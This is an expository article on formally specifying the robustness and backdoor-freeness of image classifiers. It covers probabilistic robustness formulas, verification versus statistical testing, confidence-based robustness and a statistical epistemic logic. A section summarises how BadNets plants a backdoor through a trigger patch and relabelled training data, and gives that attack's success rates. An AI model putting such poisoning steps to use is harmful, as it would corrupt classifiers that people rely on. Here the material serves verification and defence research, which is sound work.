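# Formal specification of robustness and backdoor properties of neural networks using statistical predicates

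## Networks, robustness, backdoors and what a specification is

A formal specification of a neural network states precisely what the network must do, in a form that a program can check. Researchers try to write specifications for two safety requirements on image classifiers, robustness and the absence of backdoors. A robust network keeps its answer when someone changes the input slightly. A network free of backdoors contains no hidden pattern that forces an answer chosen by an attacker. Real networks often cannot meet either requirement without exceptions, so many specifications use statistical predicates, which are true-or-false statements that the probability of some event lies in a given interval. For example, "At least 99% of the slightly changed images keep their label" is a statistical predicate about robustness, and "This patch sends at least 90% of images to class 7" is one about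 backdoors.

### Classifiers and local robustness

A classifier is a function that assigns one label to each input. A neural network usually does this by computing a score for every possible label and returning the label with the highest score. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) uses a digit recogniser as its example. The network takes 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image, and produces ten scores, one per digit. Between the input and the output are three hidden layers of ten neurons each. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same image always gets the same label.

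As a small example, suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and chooses among three labels. The pixel values $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and the scores are $3x_1$ for "stop sign", $3x_2$ for "speed limit" and a constant 1 for "warning". The input $x = (0.6, 0.5)$ has scores 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0, so the classifier labels it "stop sign".

The perturbation set of an input is the set of changed inputs that count as close to it. A common choice is every $x'$ in which no pixel differs from $x$ by more than some $\varepsilon$, written $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Local robustness at $x$ is the requirement that the whole perturbation set share the label of $x$. With $f(x)$ for the label, Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write it in essentially this form:

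$$\forall x' :\ \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x)$$

In the two-pixel example, the most damaging change lowers $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises $x_2$ by $\varepsilon$. The two leading scores meet when $0.6-\varepsilon = 0.5+\varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The classifier is locally robust at $x$ for any smaller $\varepsilon$, but not for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because the input $(0.5, 0.6)$ has scores 1.5, 1.8 and 1.0, and the classifier labels it "speed limit".

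The formula compares the network's output at $x$ with its outputs on perturbed inputs, not with the true class. If the picture shows a warning sign, the classifier is wrong at $x$ but still locally robust there. Some definitions also require correctness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), for example, starts from a sample whose correct class is known and requires the network to output that class throughout the perturbation set.

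### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the standard method for planting a backdoor. The attacker picks a trigger, a fixed change that can be applied to any input, such as a small bright patch in the corner of an image. The attacker adds the trigger to copies of some training images, relabels those copies with a chosen target label, and trains the network on the originals and the altered copies together. The trained network labels clean images normally but gives images with the trigger the target label.

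A trigger's success rate is the fraction of inputs that receive the target label once the trigger is added. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. At most 0.09% of images with the trigger failed to receive the target label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A buyer who checks the network's accuracy on held-out clean images therefore has no reason to reject it. On photographs of American traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the network label 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network made the same error on a photograph of a stop sign with a real Post-it note stuck to it.

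Gu and colleagues also trained a network to classify every stamped digit as the next digit up, so the attack has no single target label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists later attacks that vary the trigger's position in the image, use sunglasses or earrings as physical triggers, or leave the labels of the poisoned examples unchanged. Pham and Sun consider only one patch, at the same position on every image, and measure its success rate on a chosen test set.

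An attack on local robustness can use a different change for each image, but a single backdoor trigger has to work on nearly all images. In logical terms, the two attacks put "for every image" and "there is a change" in opposite orders. Backdoor-freeness, the property that no trigger in a stated family reaches a stated success rate, therefore needs a separate formula.

### Why perception resists specification

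A specification of a network usually has a condition on inputs, $\Phi$, and a condition on outputs, $\Psi$. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as the pair $(\Phi, \Psi)$, which a network $N$ meets if $\Psi(N(x))$ holds for every $x$ that satisfies $\Phi$. For a network that sorts lists, an engineer can state both conditions completely. The input can be any list, and the output must contain the same items in ascending order. For local robustness, $\Phi$ is "within $\varepsilon$ of this image" and $\Psi$ is "the stop-sign score is the highest".

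For the tasks people want networks to perform, neither part of the specification is available. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues pointed out that researchers were building verification tools for networks but writing surprisingly little about what those tools should verify. They judged a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" when the task imitates human perception, for which the usual example is pedestrian detection. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but notes that each of these is as hard to specify as "pedestrian". *CAMUS* (2019) identifies problems with both parts of the specification. Every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. Stating that a car detected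 all pedestrians also requires knowing whether the image contains any and where they are, which the pixels alone do not formally provide.

One option is to specify the whole system. Seshia and colleagues write the requirement on an emergency braking system as $G\,[\text{moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist} > \Delta]$, which means that whenever the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle exceeds $\Delta$. The formula does not involve pixels, but it also does not break down into a specification for the car's network. The constraints that these researchers derived from such formulas only guide the search for failures. Another option is to generate the images. *CAMUS* proposes using a simulator, where the scene parameters determine where the pedestrian stands. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses models that turn a configuration into an image, which adds a statistical component to the analysis.

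The third option, on which robustness and backdoor specifications depend, is to use a reference in place of a definition. A formula can require that images near a particular image of a stop sign keep its label, without defining "stop sign". *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019) describes an attack on a given input $x$ as a search for an $x^*$ that meets three constraints: $x^*$ is an admissible input, its distance from $x$ respects a bound, and the network's behaviour on it differs from its behaviour on $x$ in a stated way. Robustness means that no such $x^*$ exists. By varying the constraints, the paper expresses many attacks that other papers had formulated in incompatible terms. For backdoors, a dataset can serve as the reference, because a success rate is computed over a list of images and requires no definition of what they show.

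Borrowed references have drawbacks. A formula about the neighbourhood of one image doesn't constrain distant images, and it treats all label changes alike, although Seshia and colleagues stress that some misclassifications matter far more than others for the car. If the formula were extended to require every close pair of images to share a label, no classifier with two or more labels could pass, because images on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Seshia and colleagues' global version requires only that close inputs have similar outputs. It is a hyperproperty, meaning that a check has to compare the network's outputs on two or more inputs.

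### Four quantities called "output probability"

The sentence "the network outputs 'stop sign' with probability at least 0.9" has four readings, and a formula has no definite meaning unless it specifies one of them. Below, $c$ is a label, $z_c$ its score, and $f_s$ the classifier that training produces from random seed $s$.

| Quantity | Drawn at random | Held fixed | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
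| Softmax score | nothing | network, input | $e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$ |
| Frequency over perturbations | $x'$ from a distribution on the perturbation set | network, original input | $\Pr_{x'}[f(x') = c]$ |
| Frequency over a dataset | $x$ from a dataset $D$ | network | $\Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) = c]$ |
| Frequency over training runs | the seed $s$ | training procedure, input | $\Pr_s[f_s(x) = c]$ |

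The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For the two-pixel example at $(0.6, 0.5)$ it gives 0.457, 0.338 and 0.205. Many papers call these numbers probabilities, although the calculation involves no randomness. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that the name would be justified if about 80 of every 100 predictions with a softmax score of 0.8 were correct. They found that the networks of the time were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer image models tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of data, so a reader cannot correct the score by always lowering it. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes medical systems that send low-confidence images to a physician, so confident errors skip the review.

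The fraction of perturbed inputs that keep their label is different from the softmax score. Suppose $x'$ is uniformly random in the square with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ around $(0.6, 0.5)$. The label changes only where $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, a triangle in one corner that covers an eighth of the square. So 87.5% of perturbed inputs keep the label "stop sign", although its softmax score at $(0.6, 0.5)$ is 0.457 and local robustness is false there. Probabilistic robustness is the weaker property that a randomly perturbed input keeps its label with at least a stated probability, so it holds here for any stated probability up to 87.5%. This figure depends on the distribution as well as the network. Randomized smoothing, a defence that NIST describes, uses Gaussian noise and returns the most likely label under it.

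Accuracy and success rate are frequencies over a dataset. Pham and Sun evaluate a trigger by stamping it on 10,000 MNIST test images and counting how many get the target label. A trigger that makes the target label score only slightly higher than the others on 9,000 images has the same success rate as one that gives it a softmax score near 1 on those images.

How often an outcome occurs across training runs is a property of the training procedure, not of any single network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, varying only the random seed. Of these networks, 36.2% classified one particular test image correctly, but each network is either always right or always wrong about that image.

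Networks from the same training script can differ widely in proven robustness. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks from different seeds and ran a verifier on 100 test images for each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with proven local robustness at $\varepsilon = 0.007$ averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The sample is small, with ten seeds and one architecture. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so some of the spread may come from proofs it did not finish. Even so, a robustness proof for one network is poor evidence that another network from the same script is robust.

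### Verification, testing and statistical evidence

Testing shows only how the network behaves on the inputs tested, whereas verification proves the property for every input in a region. The calculation that put the limit at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ was a small verification, because one inequality covered infinitely many $x'$. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that real verifiers commonly search for a counterexample, an input in the region on which the property fails. If none exists, the property holds.

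A verifier can return one of three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness can require an impractical amount of computing time, because complete verifiers split the problem into ever smaller pieces.

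Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual competition for neural network verification tools awarded 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gave none for an unknown or a timeout, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

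Even that check can depend on the software that runs the network. Many verifiers are designed for exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear in one program and vanish in another. In 2026 the organisers fixed one software version as the reference. They gave full points to a counterexample that missed the output condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, but did not let such a counterexample overturn another tool's proof. A sound verifier's guarantee therefore often applies to the network as a mathematical function, which differs very slightly from the program that runs.

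Statistical evidence comes from random samples and carries a stated chance of error. If 459 independent random perturbations all keep their label, one can conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of perturbations change it, because a failure rate of 1% or more would produce this result less than once in a hundred attempts. This supports a statistical predicate but does not prove local robustness. In the two-pixel example with $\varepsilon = 0.051$, about 0.02% of the square has the label "speed limit". A sample of 459 misses that region roughly nine times in ten, which leads to the correct conclusion that fewer than 1% of perturbations change the label, even though the classifier is not locally robust.

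Pham and Sun combine the two kinds of evidence. They draw small random batches of images, use a verifier to check whether any trigger of a given size succeeds on every image in a batch, and feed the results into a hypothesis test. When the procedure returns "SAFE", each batch result behind it is a proof about all triggers of that size, but the inference from the batches to the triggers' success rate is statistical, with error probabilities that the user sets beforehand.

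## Local robustness as a statement about probabilities

Local robustness fails if even one perturbed input gets a different label, whether such inputs make up half of the perturbation set or a tiny part of it. The probabilistic version allows failures up to a stated probability. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how likely each perturbation is, and that choice can change whether the network satisfies the property.

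### From "all" to "at least 99%"

Write $B(x)$ for the perturbation set of an input $x$, and collect the perturbed inputs that change their label in a failing set:

$$F_x = \{x' \in B(x) : f(x') \ne f(x)\}$$

Universal local robustness means that $F_x$ is empty. To weaken it, choose a probability distribution $\mu$ on $B(x)$. The failing set then has a probability $\mu(F_x)$, which is the chance that a random perturbed input changes its label. Replacing "$F_x$ is empty" with "$\mu(F_x) \le \delta$", for some tolerance $\delta$, gives probabilistic robustness:

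$$\Pr_{x' \sim \mu}[f(x') = f(x)] \ge 1-\delta$$

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) measured robustness by the probability that $s(x') \ge 0$, where $s(x')$ is the largest amount by which another label's score exceeds the original label's score. They drew $x'$ from a distribution they call the input model. With a different $s$, the same calculation covers other properties, such as whether a collision-avoidance network gives an unmanned aircraft safe steering advice.

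The new formula is still either true or false. The network, the input and $\mu$ are fixed, so $\mu(F_x)$ is a definite number even when nobody can calculate it exactly. One counterexample no longer refutes the property, so a checker has to estimate or bound $\mu(F_x)$.

For example, suppose a classifier has two input pixels and two labels, A and B. The score of A is always 0 and the score of B is $10(x_1+x_2-1.18)$, with ties going to A, so the input $x=(0.5,0.5)$ gets label A. The first pixel is changed by $d_1$ and the second by $d_2$, each drawn independently and uniformly from $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The label changes when $d_1+d_2 > 0.18$, which happens only when both changes are close to their maximum. These failures form a right triangle in one corner of the square of possible changes. The triangle's two short sides have length 0.02, so its area is 0.0002. The square's area is 0.04, so the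 label changes with probability 0.5%. Universal local robustness is therefore false, the 99% property is true, and a 99.9% property would be false.

### Four formulas

Robustness specifications differ in what they count as well as in whether they allow exceptions.

| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| Universal, one input | $\forall x' \in B(x):\ f(x') = f(x)$ |
| Probabilistic, one input | $\Pr_{x' \sim \mu}[f(x') = f(x)] \ge 1-\delta$ |
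| Share of a dataset $x_1,\dots,x_n$ | $\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \forall x' \in B(x_i),\ f(x') = f(x_i)\} \ge 1-\eta$ |
| Global and conditional | $\Pr_{x,x' \sim D}(\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert \le k*\lVert x'-x\rVert \ \mid\ \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \delta) \ge 1-\epsilon$ |

The dataset formula counts the inputs on a list that are locally robust and places no condition on the rest. Le and Cao measured the share of such inputs across training seeds, counting those their verifier could prove robust. A specification can also count inputs that are only probabilistically robust. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 229 trained networks with two measures of probabilistic robustness: the average probability that an image keeps its label, and the share of images for which this probability reaches a threshold.

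These measures can give different results. If each of 100 images changes label on 1% of perturbations, the average is 99% and every image meets a 99% threshold, but no image is locally robust. If 99 images never change label and one changes on almost all perturbations, the average is also about 99%, but 99 images are locally robust. Estimating the share of images above a threshold also takes more samples than estimating the average. *PRBench* uses 100 random perturbations per image, and at that sample size an image with a true failure rate of 2% passes a 99% threshold about 40% of the time.

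The global conditional formula comes from Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), *Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its symbols have different meanings from those in the other rows: $\delta$ is a distance, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated probability of failure, and $f(x)$ is the network's output vector, such as its softmax scores, instead of a label. Given that two inputs drawn from a distribution $D$ of real-world inputs lie within $\delta$ of each other, the distance between their outputs must be at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This bound is a Lipschitz condition. The formula is a hyperproperty because it compares two outputs, and it does not single out any input in advance. Mangal and colleagues object that people choose the inputs for local robustness ad hoc, and that the result guarantees nothing about other inputs.

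The difficulty is choosing $D$. Two independently drawn photographs are almost never within a small distance of each other, so pairs that meet the condition after the bar are extremely rare. If $D$ is a finite dataset in which no two images are that close, only pairs of identical images meet the condition, and every network satisfies the formula. A useful $D$ has to be a model that generates close but different inputs. Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown in most cases and suggest using a standard distribution instead. They propose a checking algorithm that combines abstract interpretation with sampling, but report no experiments.

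### Which form implies which

Universal local robustness implies the probabilistic form for every distribution on the perturbation set and every $\delta$. The converse can fail even at probability 1. Suppose the example's label changed only when $d_1+d_2 \ge 0.2$. The corner $(0.1, 0.1)$ would then be the only perturbation that changes the label, and uniform noise lands on any single point with probability zero. The label would stay the same with probability 1 even though universal robustness would not hold.

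That failure depends on a tie. In standard networks the scores vary continuously with the input, so if B scores strictly higher than A at some point, it also does so in a small region around that point. Probability 1 is therefore equivalent to the universal property if the distribution gives positive probability to every such region and ties go to the original label. The two are also equivalent when the perturbation set is finite and each member has positive probability, as can happen with images whose pixels take only 256 values. Webb and colleagues equate a violation probability of exactly zero with classical verification, which is correct except in edge cases where neither set of conditions holds.

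If a share $1-\eta$ of a dataset is locally robust, the average probability of keeping the label is at least $1-\eta$, because each robust image keeps its label with probability 1. The reverse doesn't hold, as the 100 images with 1% failures show.

The global conditional form neither implies local robustness nor follows from it. In the two-pixel example, the softmax score of each label changes by at most 2.5 per unit of $x_1+x_2$, and so by at most 5 times the larger of the two pixel changes. With $k=5$ and distances measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the formula therefore holds for every pair of inputs and any $D$, even with $\epsilon = 0$, but local robustness at $(0.5,0.5)$ is still false. With $k=1$, the formula can fail on pairs near the boundary that share a label.

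### The distribution can decide the verdict

In the example, the classifier, the input and the perturbation set can all stay fixed while the failure probability takes almost any value.

| How $d_1$ and $d_2$ arise | Probability of a label change | 99% property |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform on $[-0.1,0.1]$ | 0.5% | true |
| Independent, Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05, cut off at $\pm 0.1$ | 0.04% | true |
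| Equal, uniform on $[-0.1,0.1]$ | 5% | false |
| Independent, each exactly $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal chance | 25% | false |
| Opposite, $d_2 = -d_1$ | 0% | true |
| Always $(0.1, 0.1)$ | 100% | false |

Changing both pixels by the same amount resembles a change in brightness. Such changes cause failures ten times as often as independent uniform noise, even though the maximum change to each pixel is the same.

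Real images show similar differences. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested networks that sort images of colorectal tissue into nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under random changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus blur and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 had higher clean accuracy but was barely better under motion blur, at 40.74%. A specification is therefore incomplete unless it defines the process that generates the random perturbations.

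Engineers rarely know that process exactly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose specifying a set $P$ of admissible distributions and taking the lowest probability over that set:

$$\inf_{\omega \in P}\ \Pr_{x' \sim \omega}[f(x') = f(x)]$$

They prove that, averaged over inputs, this value lies between worst-case robustness and probabilistic robustness under any single distribution in $P$. If $P$ contains every distribution on the perturbation set, including those that put all their weight on one point, the value equals worst-case robustness. The last row of the table illustrates why, since a distribution concentrated on the failing corner has the same effect as an adversary who chooses that corner.

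To approximate the minimum, Wang and colleagues trained a mixture of Gaussian distributions to cause as many errors as possible. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 16/255 of the full range, 97.21% of labels stayed the same under uniform noise and 95.13% under Laplace noise, but only 76.29% under the learned noise. The last figure is not a guaranteed lower bound, because the optimisation can miss the true minimum. It evidently did in their experiments, where 84.17% of labels stayed the same under noise that could adapt to each image and 73.25% under noise that could not, although the adaptive noise should do at least as much damage.

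### Conditions on confidence

Another way to weaken universal robustness is to keep "for all perturbed inputs" but change the condition on the output. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues observe in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that a domain expert may not regard a verifier's counterexample as a real violation, for example because the network's confidence in the new label (its softmax score as a percentage) is very low.

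Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, define relaxed robustness, which permits a label change only at low confidence. With a threshold $\tau$ chosen by the user, and $\mathrm{Conf}(x')$ for the confidence of the label that the network gives $x'$, the formula is:

$$\forall x' \in B(x):\ \mathrm{Conf}(x') < \tau \ \lor\ f(x') = f(x)$$

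In one of their examples, a network labels a photograph "horse" with 85.64% confidence, and a perturbation changes the label to "deer" with 24.13% confidence. The network isn't locally robust at this photograph, but it satisfies relaxed robustness with $\tau = 80\%$ because all nearby counterexamples have low confidence. Similarly, label B has a confidence of at most 55% at the two-pixel classifier's failing corner, so relaxed robustness holds there with $\tau = 60\%$.

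A specification can also be stricter than local robustness. Under strong robustness, if the network's confidence in a label starts above one threshold, every allowed change to the input must keep that label and leave its confidence above a second, lower threshold. In the two-pixel example, changes of at most 0.09 per pixel never change the label, but they can lower the confidence in A from 86% to 50%, so strong robustness is false with thresholds of 80% and 60%. Smoothness limits how far the confidence may rise or fall. Afzal and colleagues express all of these properties by using "and" and "or" to combine confidence thresholds and linear inequalities on the scores.

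Verifiers handle linear inequalities much better than the exponentials in softmax, so the paper replaces each confidence threshold with a condition on the gap between two scores. For $\tau = 80\%$, a label counts as low-confidence if its score is less than $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ above the highest other score. The replacement is sound because a gap that small guarantees a confidence below 80%, but it can raise false alarms. With ten labels, the verifier may report a counterexample whose confidence is as low as 30.8%, since the other nine labels can share the remaining confidence. The replacement is exact when there are only two labels.

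These formulas need no distribution over perturbations, and they hold against an attacker who searches the whole perturbation set. Their weakness is that they rely on the softmax score, which can be badly calibrated. Ignoring low-confidence errors is reasonable only if the surrounding system treats low-confidence answers differently, as in the medical systems Penso describes. Most of this work concerns one input at a time. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) presented the first automated method for verifying a confidence-based form of global robustness, which compares pairs of inputs.

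### Random noise and attacks on the same networks

The gap between random and worst-case perturbations grows with the number of pixels. For example, a classifier might add up 784 pixels and change its label when the total rises by more than 10. If each pixel may move by 0.1, an attacker can raise the total by 78.4, so an attack always succeeds with about an eighth of the permitted change. Independent uniform noise mostly cancels out. Its total has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a rise of 10 has a probability below one in a billion, and a random sample of any practical size finds no failure.

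Experiments on trained networks show the same pattern. *PRBench* compares several ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, the developer searches for damaging perturbations and trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. The version below finds these perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that increases the network's error. AutoAttack is a strong, standard collection of attacks.

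| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Labels kept, uniform noise up to 0.03 | Labels kept, uniform noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The standard network has high probabilistic robustness to small noise and no measurable robustness to attack. Training with noise improves only probabilistic robustness, while adversarial training improves both kinds. Based on results like these, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness.

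That conclusion depends partly on which images are counted. The noise columns include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying their values by clean accuracy gives the share of all image-perturbation pairs for which the network is right both with and without the noise. At the 0.03 level, this share is 92.6% for the standard network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, so a user who faces only small random noise is better off with the standard network. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with 79.5% against 44.6%.

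Networks that all have some resistance to attack can also rank differently under attack and under random noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives less weight during training to the most extreme adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 32.53% of images correctly under a PGD attack, compared with 51.30% for MART, an established method. Under random noise at scale 0.2, it kept 80.62% of labels, while the MART network kept 78.29%. Another network in the same comparison, trained against a simple one-step attack, scored 0.01% under PGD and 88.88% under noise at scale 0.1. A good score under noise is therefore very weak evidence of resistance to attack.

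### Which form to demand

Webb and colleagues defend the probabilistic form with the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly make some errors under perturbation, and the manufacturer cannot tell from a verifier's "not robust" verdict whether those errors are common or extremely rare. Some risk is acceptable in most applications, so a failure probability below a threshold is enough. Mangal and colleagues add that without a malicious actor, a failure on a highly unlikely input may not matter. Worst-case robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy and can require arbitrarily many training examples, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). For some classes of problems, the probabilistic form needs no more examples than ordinary learning and reduces accuracy very little, however small the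 tolerated failure probability.

None of this helps against an attacker who chooses the perturbation. In the two-pixel example, such an attacker raises both pixels by 0.1 and succeeds every time. Even an attacker who can only guess at random, with a 0.5% chance of success per try, benefits from repeated attempts. The chance of at least one success exceeds one half after 139 independent tries and reaches 99.3% after 1,000.

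Repeated perturbations matter even without an attacker. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second, with independent noise in each, a network with a failure rate of 0.5% would mislabel a frame about every seven seconds on average. Whoever sets $\delta$ therefore has to know how many perturbed inputs the system will receive and whether one wrong label can do harm.

Much of the disagreement is about the environment. Dreossi and colleagues model the attacker as the environment in which the network operates, as an engineer verifying an aircraft controller would model the weather. If an outsider can influence the input and gains from an error, the environment includes a search for errors, so the universal form is the right one. If the perturbations come from a sensor whose noise engineers have measured, the probabilistic form describes the risk better, provided it uses the measured distribution.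 A specification can also use both forms. The two-pixel classifier is universally robust for changes of up to 0.09 per pixel and keeps its label on 99.5% of uniform perturbations up to 0.1, so an engineer could require the universal property at the smaller radius and the 99% property at the larger one.

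## Statistical epistemic logic: robustness as a property of datasets

The robustness formulas so far mix probability notation with "for all", and each needs its own explanation. A logic replaces those explanations with a fixed grammar and a rule for when each formula is true, so that people can combine requirements and prove that one implies another. *Statistical Epistemic Logic* (Kawamoto, 2019) introduced such a logic, StatEL, for hypothesis tests and data privacy. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) applied it to classifiers, and *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) extended it. StatEL is a modal logic, so a formula is true or false at a possible world, and some operators refer to other worlds. For classifiers, each possible world is a dataset. Robustness then means that a measure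 of performance stays within stated limits on the test set and on every dataset close to it.

### Knowledge and indistinguishable worlds

"Epistemic" means "concerning knowledge". Kawamoto introduces the idea with a coin that is fair in world $w_0$ and lands heads with probability 0.4 in world $w_1$. Each flip is random, but no random process selects the world, so the worlds have no probabilities, not even one half each.

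An observer who sees only a few flips cannot tell the two worlds apart. StatEL represents this with an accessibility relation, which links $w$ to $w'$ when the statistical distance between their observable data is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. For a chi-squared test, the distance from $w_0$ to $w_1$ is $0.1^2/0.5 + 0.1^2/0.5 = 0.04$. The threshold is the test's critical value, 3.84 at the 5% significance level, divided by the number of flips. With 10 flips the threshold is 0.384, so $w_1$ is accessible from $w_0$. With 97 or more flips the threshold is below 0.04, so $w_1$ is no longer accessible.

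The formula $\mathsf{K}\varphi$, read "it is known that $\varphi$", is true at $w$ if $\varphi$ is true at every world accessible from $w$. In the fair world, 97 flips are therefore enough for an observer to know that the coin is fair, but 10 are not.

Robustness uses the same operator with a different distance. The word "know" fits less well here, because $\mathsf{K}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds on all nearby datasets, whether or not anyone has checked. In *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias*, Belle (2023) points out that knowledge in StatEL comes from closeness between worlds, and contrasts this with a logic that tracks what an agent knows as it acts.

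### Formulas about rows and formulas about datasets

A test set is a table whose rows, which Kawamoto calls states, each contain an input $x$, the correct label $y$ according to a human, and the classifier's label $\hat y$. A possible world is a collection of such rows, which may repeat. The probability that a randomly drawn row has a given property is the share of rows that have it.

Static formulas describe a single row. The two main ones are $h_\ell(x)$, which is true if a human gives the input the label $\ell$, and $\psi_\ell(x)$, which is true if the classifier does. "Not" and "and" combine static formulas into longer ones. Dataset formulas describe the whole table. They can also use "not" and "and", along with the operators below, where $\psi$ stands for any static formula and $\varphi$ for any dataset formula.

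| Formula | True at dataset $w$ when |
|---|---|
| $\mathbb{P}_I\,\psi$ | the share of rows in $w$ that satisfy $\psi$ lies in the set $I$ |
| $\psi \supset \varphi$ | at least one row satisfies $\psi$, and $\varphi$ is true at the dataset made up of only those rows |
| $\Delta_T\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at $T(w)$, the dataset that a transformation $T$ makes from $w$ |
| $\psi_0 \sim_x^{\varepsilon,D} \psi_1$ | the values of $x$ in the $\psi_0$ rows and in the $\psi_1$ rows have distributions within $\varepsilon$ of each other, measured by $D$ |
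| $\mathsf{K}_a\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at every dataset accessible from $w$ under the relation named $a$ |

The first operator expresses a statistical predicate. Only a static formula can follow it, so StatEL can express that 90% of rows have a property but not that 90% of datasets do. Negating "at least 99% of rows have the property" gives "less than 99% have it", while "at least 99% of rows lack the property" is equivalent to "at most 1% have it".

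The second operator, conditioning, expresses conditional probabilities. Recall is the share of inputs in a class that the classifier assigns to that class:

$$\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,I}(x) \;=\; h_\ell(x) \supset \mathbb{P}_I\,\psi_\ell(x)$$

Ordinary implication would not capture recall. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, of which ten show stop signs, and the classifier misses all ten. The implication "if this is a stop sign, the classifier labels it a stop sign" is true of the other 990 images, so it holds with probability 99%, although recall is zero. Exchanging $h_\ell$ and $\psi_\ell$ in the recall formula gives precision, the share of the classifier's "stop sign" answers that are correct. Conditions can also be nested. In Kawamoto's pedestrian example, $\textit{sunny}(x) \supset \mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,0.95}(x)$ means that recall is 0.95 on photographs taken on sunny days, and a similar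 formula gives 0.8 for snowy days.

A conditional formula is false, not vacuously true, if no row meets the condition. Kawamoto's paper mistakenly gives $\psi \supset \bot$, where $\bot$ is a formula that is always false, as a way to state that no row satisfies $\psi$. Under the paper's definition, $\psi \supset \bot$ can never be true. The formula $\neg(\psi \supset \neg\bot)$ correctly states that no row satisfies $\psi$.

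The third operator covers any fixed procedure for changing a dataset, such as cleaning the data, adding noise or, for a backdoor, applying the same trigger to every image. The fourth expresses fairness, for example that a classifier's answers have similar distributions for men and women. The 2020 paper introduced this operator to replace a more complicated construction in the first version.

With a finite dataset, one can check any formula without $\mathsf{K}$ row by row, in time proportional to the number of rows when $T$ is simple. The result applies only to that dataset. If a classifier labels nine of ten images correctly, $\mathbb{P}_{[0.9,1]}$ is true of those ten, but a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the underlying population runs from about 56% to more than 99%.

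### An adversary with no probability attached

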